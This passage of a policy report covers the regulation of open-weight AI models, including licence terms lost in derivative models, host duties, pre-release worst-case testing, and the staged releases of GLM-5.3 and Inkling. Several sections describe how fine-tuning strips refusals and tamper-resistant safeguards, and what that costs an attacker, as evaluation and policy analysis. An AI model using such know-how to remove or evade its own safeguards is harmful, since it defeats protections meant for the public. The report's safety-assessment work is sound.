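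SB 1047 thus ended up with broad duties before release and narrow ones afterwards, which fits what an open developer can do. This did not satisfy critics, who worried that liability would discourage companies such as Meta from publishing weights at all, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. The bill reduced that liability somewhat by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a legal version of marginal risk. But it still prohibited release where there was an "unreasonable risk" that someone else's modified version would enable a catastrophe, and developers would have had to guess what a court would consider unreasonable.

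Committee amendments to SB 53 in 2025 required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The California Assembly's analysis contrasts this with SB 1047, which required them to maintain the ability to do so. An open-weight developer can make this disclosure truthfully with almost no effort.

### Components and free licences in the age-check law

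California's age-attestation law, AB 1043, had a second drafting problem besides the missing user accounts described earlier. Slater explains that the law appeared to make people responsible for age checks if they had merely contributed code to an operating system or application. Someone who maintained a small library for displaying dates might have had to check the ages of people using software she had never heard of.

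A later bill, AB 1856, revised both parts. It clarified that the law covers complete consumer applications and operating systems, not the components inside them, and added the exclusion for freely licensed software. Colorado adopted a similar approach.

The exclusion for components would work well in an AI law. A volunteer who maintains a program for loading datasets cannot tell which of the thousands of models that may use it will be dangerous. Without an explicit exclusion, a broad phrase such as "anyone who contributes to the development of a model" could cover this volunteer.

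The exclusion for free licences is harder to copy. In the age-check law, a free licence is a rough sign that the software does not come from a company with user accounts. But a large company can publish a free operating system and still run accounts for its users, and read literally, the exclusion covers that company too. With AI, the licence indicates even less about control before release, because a company that plans to publish under Apache 2.0 can first test its model as thoroughly as any closed developer. A more precise rule would exempt people from a duty because they lack the means to meet it, for instance by exempting providers that operate no user accounts from checking users' ages.

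### Stewards in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, largely leaves out free software supplied outside commercial activity. But companies build a lot of free software into their products, and nonprofit foundations often maintain it. The Act created the role of steward for these foundations. A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that provides sustained support for free software intended for commercial use.

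Article 24 requires a steward to have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting of them. When the authorities ask, the steward must cooperate with them and show them its documentation. It must report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development.

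The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the Act applies from December 2027. An early warning is due within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or one month after the fuller notice for a severe incident. Authorities can order a steward to fix its failings, but Article 64 does not allow them to fine it.

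This is a useful precedent for organisations such as EleutherAI that maintain tools or community models. A foundation can run a contact address, keep a written policy and pass on warnings, and it has little reason to hide problems if it cannot be bankrupted by a fine for reporting late. The exemption from fines would be harder to justify for Alibaba or Meta, which publish weights as part of a larger business. The Act avoids this problem by treating companies that place software on the market commercially as manufacturers, with full duties.

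The steward role has limits as a template for AI law. A steward must be a legal person, so a loose group of volunteers cannot be one. The Act also relies on vulnerabilities being fixable by changing the code, but a model's tendency to help with dangerous requests may not be fixable that way. The Act clearly covers the libraries that run AI models, but it is less clear that a file of weights alone counts as software.

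### What model cards tell the next user

Dividing duties by knowledge works only if each party passes on what it knows. On Hugging Face, developers do this mainly through a model card, a page of text and labels that accompanies the model's files. Of the 500 most downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined, 498 had a card, but only 376 had safety information and 106 had a policy on acceptable use.

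The figure of 376 may be too high, because the researchers searched for safety-related keywords, and a card can mention security without reporting a test. They found many general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no details of what anyone had tested or how the safeguards failed. The amount of safety documentation depended on who had made the model and was almost unrelated to how often people downloaded it, so market pressure alone is unlikely to produce better cards.

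Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card with three main parts: which models and synthetic data shaped the new model, how the developer trained its safety behaviour, and how the model responds to realistic attempts at misuse. They put a model's origins ahead of its benchmark scores. That makes sense for the medical company's version, since the clinic could look up the nonprofit's tests once it knew which model the company had built on. They accept that developers may report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosts as a remedy. They also accept that long mandatory disclosures often go unread. They expect this to matter less for programmers than for consumers, but a clinic with no technical staff may be closer to a consumer.

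They also want developers to write use restrictions into the licence rather than in a separate policy. An open-source licence could override a separate policy, and American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a user could reach only through a link and never accepted. But a restrictive licence is also legally uncertain, because copyright may not protect weights at all.

A developer can sometimes include such restrictions and still keep the EU's open-source waivers. The Commission's guidelines allow narrow, proportionate safety terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using the model to develop weapons would probably qualify.

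### Use restrictions lost in modified versions

Licence restrictions on harmful uses help only if the next user can find them. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tracked these restrictions through an October 2025 snapshot of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face. They identified about 1.03 million links between a model and a version made from it. From 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, they traced 133,812 descendants, up to ten generations away.

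The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half about every 1.3 generations. Xu and colleagues also tested whether someone could determine from public information which terms, if any, applied to a model. This was possible for only 38% of the versions made directly from a restricted original. The figure was higher in some of the next three generations, but fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh generation the "governance horizon" because beyond it at least 80% of models lack enough public evidence to determine which terms apply.

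The first generation of modified models matters more for policy than the seventh, because most modified models are only a few generations from the original and the record is already lost for 62% of direct descendants. The medical company's customers could easily have this problem if the nonprofit had used a restrictive licence.

Modifiers lose this information because copying weights does not copy the licence. Someone who fine-tunes a model has to write the terms into a new card, and many people leave them out or write more permissive ones. Laufer and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemma models, whose terms forbid certain uses and require people to pass on a copy of the agreement, yet some descendants carry looser licences. Merging models can also obscure the terms. Merged models with both restricted and unrestricted parents received a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases, compared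 with 4.5% when all the parents with known terms were restricted. The difference is small, and Xu and colleagues caution that the age of the models may explain part of it.

More information is lost when programmers build applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.4% of restrictions on the use of models carried over to the licences of software projects that used those models. The missing restrictions are probably not all violations, since a programmer may license her own code freely while the model keeps its original terms. But someone who read only the project's licence would not learn about the restriction.

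Xu and colleagues compared these results with PyPI, the main public library of Python software. They followed PyPI packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derivative software to remain free, and scored how restrictive the licences of dependent packages were. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.42 over two steps and then levelled off instead of approaching zero. They attribute the difference to PyPI's machine-readable dependency lists, which let anyone trace a package back to its sources. The comparison is suggestive at most because the two measures differ, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

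None of this cancels anyone's legal obligations. A restriction may still bind a modifier who never saw it, as Xu and colleagues point out. But it does mean that developers should not count a licence term as a strong safeguard when they assess risk. For example, SafeTune's makers published models with weakened refusals under a licence that forbids using them to degrade the safety of deployed models. They describe this restriction as the mechanism that limits the danger. It may deter a company with lawyers, but it will not stop someone who copies the models anonymously.

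### What hosts can reasonably check

Hosts are in the best position to repair this loss, because most versions pass through a few websites. Tse and colleagues also expect hosts and deployers to take over the identity checks and usage monitoring that a closed provider would do itself. Hosts can feasibly check identities for a small number of risky models, but they can't monitor usage beyond counting downloads and watching for complaints unless they also run the model for their users.

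The easiest check for a host is whether the uploader has named a licence and any parent model, and it could refuse to publish a model until they have. It could then display the parent's terms automatically, as *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) recommends for models and datasets. The same paper cites a finding that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in machine-readable labels, so a voluntary field is not enough.

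Xu and colleagues simulated three such policies. Two of them copied terms from parent to child, and had no effect on the seven-generation horizon until the host applied them to more than half of the models with missing information. They failed because many model families have no stated terms anywhere to copy. The third policy required a declaration for every model. Enforcing it for half of the models with missing information moved the horizon to 8.5 generations on average, and enforcing it for three quarters moved the horizon to almost 20.

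That result partly reflects how the simulation counts success. When no ancestor had stated any terms, the policy assigned a restrictive licence by default. This makes a model's status clear, but it may impose a restriction that nobody intended. A host should instead label such a model "terms unknown" and ask the original developer what terms apply.

Software that links models automatically also makes mistakes. About 94% of the links that Xu and colleagues' software found were correct, judged against another AI model's reading of the same pages. That is good for research, but at that rate roughly 60,000 of every million links would be wrong. Uploaders therefore need a quick way to correct a label, especially if a wrong one could lead to removal.

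A volunteer host cannot test every model, and it would be wasteful for a large host to do so. But since 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face account for nearly all downloads, the company could cover most use by testing about 44,000 of them. If an automated test cost $10 in computing, the total would be about $440,000. A host could run the test once a model passed a certain number of downloads and show the result on the model's page, though this would miss a dangerous model that only a few criminals download. The host should not remove a model merely for failing to refuse harmful requests, because researchers need such models and many unmodified base models don't refuse either.

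For rare and serious cases, requiring hosts to act on reports is more practical than requiring them to search for harmful models. The EU's Digital Services Act already takes this approach to user content. Hosts must let people report illegal material and can lose their protection from liability if they know about it and leave it up, but they have no general duty to monitor uploads. An AI law would need to define which models are illegal. Versions made specifically to produce sexual images of children are the clearest candidates, and their names, descriptions and sample images often reveal their purpose. A general model that could help with a cyberattack is much harder to classify, and a host that faces large penalties for a wrong guess will tend to remove too many models.

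Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider, so the host does not take on the duty to assess it. This is sensible because Hugging Face cannot reconstruct how millions of models were trained. But it can record who uploaded each file, keep what uploaders declared, and forward warnings to the people who made or downloaded later versions. If the nonprofit found a serious flaw in its model, Hugging Face could notify the medical company within minutes, provided the company had named the model it started from.

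## Assessing risk before weights are published

A developer who publishes weights gives other people a starting point for further training, so a test of the released model covers only part of the risk. Further training can add a lot, as it did for Z.AI's models. The company released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. Both use the same base model, and according to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, all the gains came from later stages of training. On ExploitBench, the test that uses weaknesses in Chrome's engine, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, a larger test of the ability to write working attacks, GLM-5.2 solved 39 of 869 tasks within six hours and GLM-5.3 solved 130. Few attackers have Z.AI's expertise or computing power, but one that did could have attempted similar training on the weights released in June.

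Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. One test had written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The model scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored higher than the experts.

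In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters with and without their safeguards, and found that the difference in dangerous capabilities widened as the models got larger. Testing only the released version, with its safeguards in place, is therefore most misleading for the largest models, which are the ones regulators worry about most.

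An assessment that takes this into account has six steps. The developer describes the threats, tests the model's capabilities, repeats the tests on versions altered as an attacker might alter them, compares the results with models already available, decides whether and how to release the model, and records the reasons. OpenAI's study is a good example to follow through these steps because it covers its design, its results and many of its weaknesses.

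### Threat scenarios and capability tests

A threat scenario specifies an attacker, a harm and the amount of help that would count as dangerous. In biology, OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. However, Wallace and colleagues assumed that the attacker who alters the model would be a skilled team that could collect specialist data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

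This scenario leaves out people who make a model more dangerous by accident. METR (2025), a nonprofit that reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result. Such a company might use too little compute to become a provider under the EU's one-third rule, in which case nobody would have assessed its version. A developer can reduce this problem by adding at least one scenario in which a legitimate user retrains the model on specialist data.

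The capability tests should measure skills the attacker would lack, and the model should not be able to find the answers online. For one test, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out laboratory procedures they had used themselves and not seen on the internet. The scientists then described mistakes in particular steps and asked what had gone wrong. OpenAI kept 52 procedures and had 12 experts answer one question on each, to compare the model with people who do this work. For hacking, the company used puzzles from security competitions and five simulated networks, which were simpler than a real company's systems.

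### What worst-case testing found

Wallace and colleagues first trained a version of the model that almost never refused and found that it kept its other abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, giving them a web browser for biology and 264 practice puzzles for hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

The biology version improved on many tests but still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The researchers compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

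The hacking version barely improved. Its gain on the hardest puzzles was within the margin of error, and no version broke into any of the five networks without hints. Repeated attempts could partly make up for lack of skill, since the researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the hardest puzzles given 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one inside a live network would probably set off alarms.

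Extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking skills, but it more than doubled GLM's scores on tests of its ability to write attacks. Wallace and colleagues attribute their result to the extensive training gpt-oss had already received. Most of its failures were also general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands, and practice at hacking did not fix them. A regulator who added the same allowance for later improvement to every model's score would overestimate some models and badly underestimate others, so developers have to run the experiment on their own models.

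The study's "worst case" is only the worst result that one team achieved. The researchers used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and did not try to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out before training. A better attacker might get further, so a regulator should treat the result as a minimum and leave a margin above it. However, the study also made gpt-oss look more dangerous compared with rival open models than it was, because the researchers did not give those models the same extra training.

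### Safeguards that fail when others test them

A developer could count a safeguard in the assessment if it survived fine-tuning. In 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues presented one in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and reported that it was the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered. That December, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues warned that the usual evaluations of such defences can make them look more durable than they are. Tse and colleagues repeat this warning in their framework for open-weight developers.

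Safeguards tend to do worse when someone other than their inventor tests them, because the inventor can try only so many attacks and an attacker needs only one that the inventor did not try. According to *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a common set of tests for such defences, researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (single adjustments of the weights). The best figure from independent testers is several hundred. In the benchmark's own tests of current defences, most of those added after the main phase of training failed.

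The same tests showed that a developer cannot rely on results from another model family. Base and finished versions differed in how well they resisted tampering, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3. Casper is even more pessimistic in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. He says current defences withstand dozens of steps of tampering at most, and counts about 7,000 published models whose safeguards people have deliberately removed.

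A developer should therefore assume that an attacker will remove the model's refusals. A more durable safeguard should get credit only after someone who did not invent it has tested it. The result should be stated as the money, data and expertise an attacker would need to defeat the safeguard. The number of training steps is of little use to a regulator, because the cost of a step depends on the size of the model and the amount of text processed in that step.

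### Filtering the training data

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has held up better, because fine-tuning cannot bring back knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered text and then trying to teach them the missing material. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that the models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens about biological threats. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% as much compute as the training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

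That is far more resistance than the other safeguards have shown, but the attack was cheap. It took about

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP,

which would cost about $17 at the computing prices assumed earlier. At the same amount of text per step, 300 steps would cost about 50 cents. The attacker in OpenAI's scenario could afford nearly 60,000 times as much computing as the *Deep Ignorance* attack used. However, that attacker would probably run out of text first. The main strength of filtering may be that an attacker has to find the dangerous material again, which money for chips does not solve.

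A weak filter may achieve very little. OpenAI removed some hazardous text from the training data of gpt-oss and cut the material from several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well in biology. A model may learn much the same facts from half the documents as from all of them. A rule should therefore require developers to report what the filter removed and what difference it made, since saying only that they filtered the data establishes neither.

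Later research suggests that filtering may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, instead of whole documents, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The effect grew with the amount of training. In the filtered subject, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. This is encouraging, but GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, is about 400 times the size of the largest model they tested.

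Filtering training data is also the usual safeguard for specialised biology models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers found that fine-tuning the model on those genomes improved some of the abilities the filter was meant to limit. They had no unfiltered version for comparison, so they could not tell how much protection the filter had given. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a better experiment, in which researchers train protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering. They then measure how much compute is needed to recover the lost ability, which regulators also need to know for language models.

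Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using a dangerous document that someone gives it or that it finds through a search. The developer also has to decide whether to filter before training starts. If the law requires an assessment only before release, the developer may discover the problem when fixing it would mean retraining the model. A short plan written before training, listing the dangerous subjects and what the developer will do about each, would avoid this and take little work.

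### Three zones for a release decision

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI based its decision to publish the weights on two questions. The first was whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. An internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not achieved this. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well.

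Tse and colleagues provide for outcomes between publishing and withholding. Their framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI sorts models into three zones according to the risk that remains after the developer has taken precautions:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable both for the model itself and for altered versions, including malicious ones. The developer publishes the weights with ordinary documentation and watches for feedback.
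- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and the hosts. The developer restricts access or widens it in stages, for instance by offering the model through an API while deciding about the weights.
- In the red zone, the model has crossed a limit for a particular danger, such as biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again. If a published model turns out to belong here, only defences elsewhere in society can help.

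The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights because most of its precautions end when the developer publishes the weights and gives up control of access. If a model's risk is tolerable only with monitoring, waiting two weeks between release stages does not make it tolerable without monitoring. Either the model or the world's defences must improve between stages, and the developer must be willing to stop the release if neither does.

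### Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and worked on the safeguards. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety reasons for delaying weights. Concordia AI is not neutral, since it wrote its framework jointly with Z.AI. Still, the decision showed that a company can delay an open release without cancelling it.

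The delay probably did some good. Z.AI disclosed 2,436 vulnerabilities that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects, and an attacker gains nothing from a flaw once everyone has installed the fix. But two weeks gives volunteer maintainers little time to repair their code, and users even less time to update. Z.AI also announced the length of the delay at the start, which suggests that it expected to publish whatever its partners found. It spent part of the time on safeguards that people could later remove. Axios notes that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after publication.

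In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software projects often publish the code for a fix some time before users receive the update, which leaves time for such attacks. Browser makers can shorten that interval, but they need to know about the danger before attackers have the weights. A longer trial of GLM-5.3 might have prepared people for this. A staged release should therefore include the organisations whose products a model might be used to attack, and should last long enough for them to change how they work.

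Z.AI also had some control over how dangerous its model became. Axios reports that the company trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, although the model card calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. An assessment that starts after training would miss the decision to teach the model this skill.

### Thinking Machines and the EU code

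Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. It held back a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until testing was complete, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July, explains how the company assessed both models. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It also used fine-tuning to make versions that complied with harmful requests, and found them no more dangerous than existing open models.

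The company did not report training these versions to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Its test shows what happens when someone removes the refusals, but not what abilities a well-funded team could add. This test may be enough for a model that is less capable than the best open ones. The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

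| | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Inkling (Thinking Machines) | GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing | Removed refusals, then trained for biology and hacking | Removed refusals | No results in the model card |
| Outsiders' role before release | Reviewed the methods and helped run biology tests | Four organisations tested the model | Security partners tested the model |
| Published evidence | Scores, with margins of error for the main tests | Conclusions without scores | Scores for coding and hacking, but none for safeguards |

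For future models, Thinking Machines proposes moving from an API with limited access to wider access with monitoring, and then to open weights if the evidence supports it. At one stage, people could fine-tune the model on the company's computers. This would give users much of the benefit of open weights, while the company could still cut off anyone who misused the model. It would also bring in business, since Thinking Machines already sells such a service. The company does not specify what evidence would justify or halt each move, but it promises a fuller framework with stop conditions.

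The EU allows a developer less discretion. Inkling uses 41 billion parameters for each token and trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to Willison (2026), in *Inkling*. By the usual formula, that is

6 × (4.1 × 10^10) × (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

just above the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Besides the duties described earlier for this class, Tse and colleagues' summary of the EU's code of practice lists adversarial testing. The code is voluntary, but the Act imposes similar duties on developers who don't sign it.

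The code's emphasis on safeguards before release makes the most sense for filtering training data, because fine-tuning removes most other safeguards. Legislators who copy the phrase "adversarial testing" should also state that, for open weights, it includes altering the model. Otherwise, a developer might test the model only with hostile prompts.

### How much testing a weaker model needs

Few developers have come close to this standard. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026, using four criteria for evaluations that fit the particular risks of open weights. One family met all four, and most met none. A legislator could not simply write existing practice into law, because in most cases developers do little evaluation of this kind.

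But requiring every developer to run OpenAI's full study would be wasteful. An attacker's budget of a million dollars is more than 60% of what the nonprofit in the earlier examples spent training its 32-billion-parameter model. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies the EU law principle of proportionality. An evaluation must provide enough information to be useful, and where two evaluations are equally effective, the developer should be able to use the less burdensome one. Regulators need to know what each test costs and what it reveals to apply this principle, so the paper recommends that researchers document both.

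Some of the costs can be estimated for the nonprofit:

| Part of the assessment | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data, at under 1% of training compute | Less than $16,000 |
| Making a version that does not refuse, with 100 million tokens | $27 |
| Ten runs of each version on one of AISI's test networks, at GLM-5.2's price | $920 |

Without the filtering, the computing would cost less than $1,000. The larger expense is the time of people who can design the tests and interpret the results. The test of laboratory mistakes took a dozen experts just to establish the human score, which a small project could not repeat. Such a project could still use the test if a government institute maintained it and ran it for developers without publishing the questions. The public would then pay to design the test once, instead of every project that publishes a model paying to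 design its own.

A proportionate assessment could start with an open model that has already been through worst-case testing, such as gpt-oss-120b. The nonprofit would remove its own model's refusals and run both models on the same short set of tests. If its model were clearly weaker at everything dangerous, the nonprofit could stop there. If its model came close on any test, the nonprofit would have to find out what further training could add. The reference model must have been through worst-case testing because otherwise a series of developers could each compare their model with the previous developer's, and nobody would have tested any of them thoroughly.

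This shortcut would be unsafe for some small models. A small model trained on the genetics of viruses may have abilities that general tests would not reveal, and image generators need their own tests because small ones already cause serious harm. A model that runs on a phone may also give many more people access to an existing ability. For Inkling, Thinking Machines asked whether the model's accessibility, or its handling of images and sound, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Most volunteer projects could answer such questions in a page.

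### Signs of a poor assessment

A regulator or customer can spot many weak assessments without rerunning the tests. The most obvious sign is reliance on how often the released model refuses, which Wallace and colleagues found in earlier open releases, including some from Google and Meta. A very high refusal rate can also prevent a proper test. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. A developer that reports a low score for a dangerous ability should also state how many of the failures were refusals.

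Another sign is that outsiders cannot tell which result would have stopped the release. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for a High rating. The company replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain the reasoning behind them. Its study was otherwise thorough, but readers have to trust the company about where the limit was. A developer that writes down its limits before testing, and gives them to an authority if it cannot publish them, can show much more convincingly that it did not adjust them to fit the result.

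Thinking Machines explained its tests of Inkling 16 days after publishing the weights, and Willison found the model card that came with the release much shorter than he expected from an American laboratory. The tests took place earlier, but outsiders could not question them while the company could still have decided not to publish. Government testing that starts after release also comes too late to affect that decision. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the model became available for anyone to download.

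Some developers publish no risk assessment. Özcan and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework, and that Mistral, a French developer of open models, had published a framework for moderating inputs but none for testing capabilities. A model card can also report many scores without assessing risk. The card for GLM-5.3 compares it with other models on 16 benchmarks, none of which measures whether it refuses harmful requests or how long its safeguards last.

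Finally, a developer might reuse an old assessment for a new model. Tse and colleagues would require new tests of the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. GLM-5.3 had the same base model as GLM-5.2 but scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench, so it would have needed new tests rather than the older model's assessment.

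## Auditing open models

A developer that assesses its own model also decides which tests to run and which results to publish. In an audit, an outsider does some of this work. Legislators use "audit" to mean three tasks: testing the model, checking how the developer reached its decisions, and verifying what the developer has told the public. Anyone who has the weights can test the model, but the other two tasks usually require the developer's help.

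### What outsiders can check without permission

In a *model test*, the auditor measures what the model can do, tries to get past its safeguards and, if the weights are available, alters it as an attacker might. An open model is in some ways easier to test than a closed one because the developer cannot see the questions, change the model halfway through or close the auditor's account. A second auditor can also repeat the work on the same files.

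The main practical obstacle is hardware. At one byte each, GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters need ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Renting all ten would cost about $20 an hour at the prices assumed earlier, which a university and many small nonprofits can afford.

A more serious problem is that outside auditors can't test a model before its release unless the developer cooperates, as Inkling's developer did with the four organisations that tested it early. Openness therefore makes it easy to discover that a model should not have been released, but only when it is too late to prevent the release.

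A *process check* examines how the developer made its decisions. The auditor might ask whether staff set their limits before they saw the results, who had the power to stop the release, and whether anyone objected. The auditor cannot learn this from the model's weights. For example, OpenAI declined to share its biology thresholds with METR, and METR could not have found them by testing gpt-oss. Some community projects are easier to check than companies because volunteers argue about changes in public and keep every version of the code, though these records include only what people chose to write down.

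*Verifying claims* means taking the developer's published statements one at a time and finding out whether they are true. The access this requires depends on the claim:

| Developer's claim | What anyone can do with the weights | What else an auditor may need |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores 54% on a hacking test | Rerun the test, if it is public | The exact tools and settings the developer used |
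| The model lacks dangerous biological knowledge | Question the model, then try to teach it the missing material | Records of what the developer removed from the training data |
| Training took less than 10^25 FLOP | Count the parameters | Training logs, to count the tokens |
| An internal safety group approved the release | Nothing | Minutes, messages and interviews |

Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from the training data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. Outsiders have tested how well the published model hacks, but they would need the training data to confirm that the company cut anything.

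Legal thresholds depend on training compute. For the company's model in the earlier examples, nobody can tell from the files whether training used 33 trillion tokens, just under the EU's threshold, or 36 trillion, just over it. A rule that excused open developers from audits because "anyone can inspect the model" would leave nobody to check the compute figure that determines whether the rule applies.

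### The federal proposals

By December 2026 there were three substantial frontier AI bills in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that they had a similar structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth proposal, a draft Anthropic had been circulating among legislators, leaked in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's terms.

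| Proposal | Who examines the model | What happens to a developer about to publish weights |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Must pass tests against government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block the release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Must wait for approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Can publish unless the government blocks the model; no binding federal safety standards |
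| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Can publish unless a federal court orders otherwise |

All four concern frontier developers, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how narrow that group might be. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, explains that every developer above this threshold would have to produce transparency and incident reports. The annual independent audit would start with developers that also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. One supporter, quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, said that tying coverage to spending "avoids one-size-fits-all mandates"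 and spares smaller innovators. The three imaginary projects would not need an audit, and neither would Inkling, which used about a ninth of the threshold compute.

The July definition could still affect people who build on open models, because it counts the original training and "any subsequent substantial modification" together. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and another firm trains it further with 6 × 10^24, at a cost of about $8 million. The total is 1.01 × 10^26. The second firm did only 6% of the training, but it might now have to file transparency and incident reports for a model whose early history it doesn't know. If the revised bill keeps this wording, its drafters should specify whose compute counts.

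An annual audit also fits closed models better than open ones. If an auditor visits every January and the developer publishes a new model in March, the next audit comes ten months after the release. The provider of a closed model can still correct the problems the auditor finds. For open weights, the law should tie audits to releases instead of requiring them every year.

The bills also differ in what auditors would check developers against. Without binding federal standards, an auditor under the revised FRONTIER Act would probably have to rely heavily on the company's own safety plan, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass easily. The SAFE draft comes closest to the request in the September coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). In California, where SB 53 lets companies design their own plans, official recommendations from 18 November also call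 for baseline standards set by the state, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

### Permission to publish under the SAFE draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the SAFE draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Critics say it would require developers to get permission before publishing weights and make them liable for versions that other people modify.

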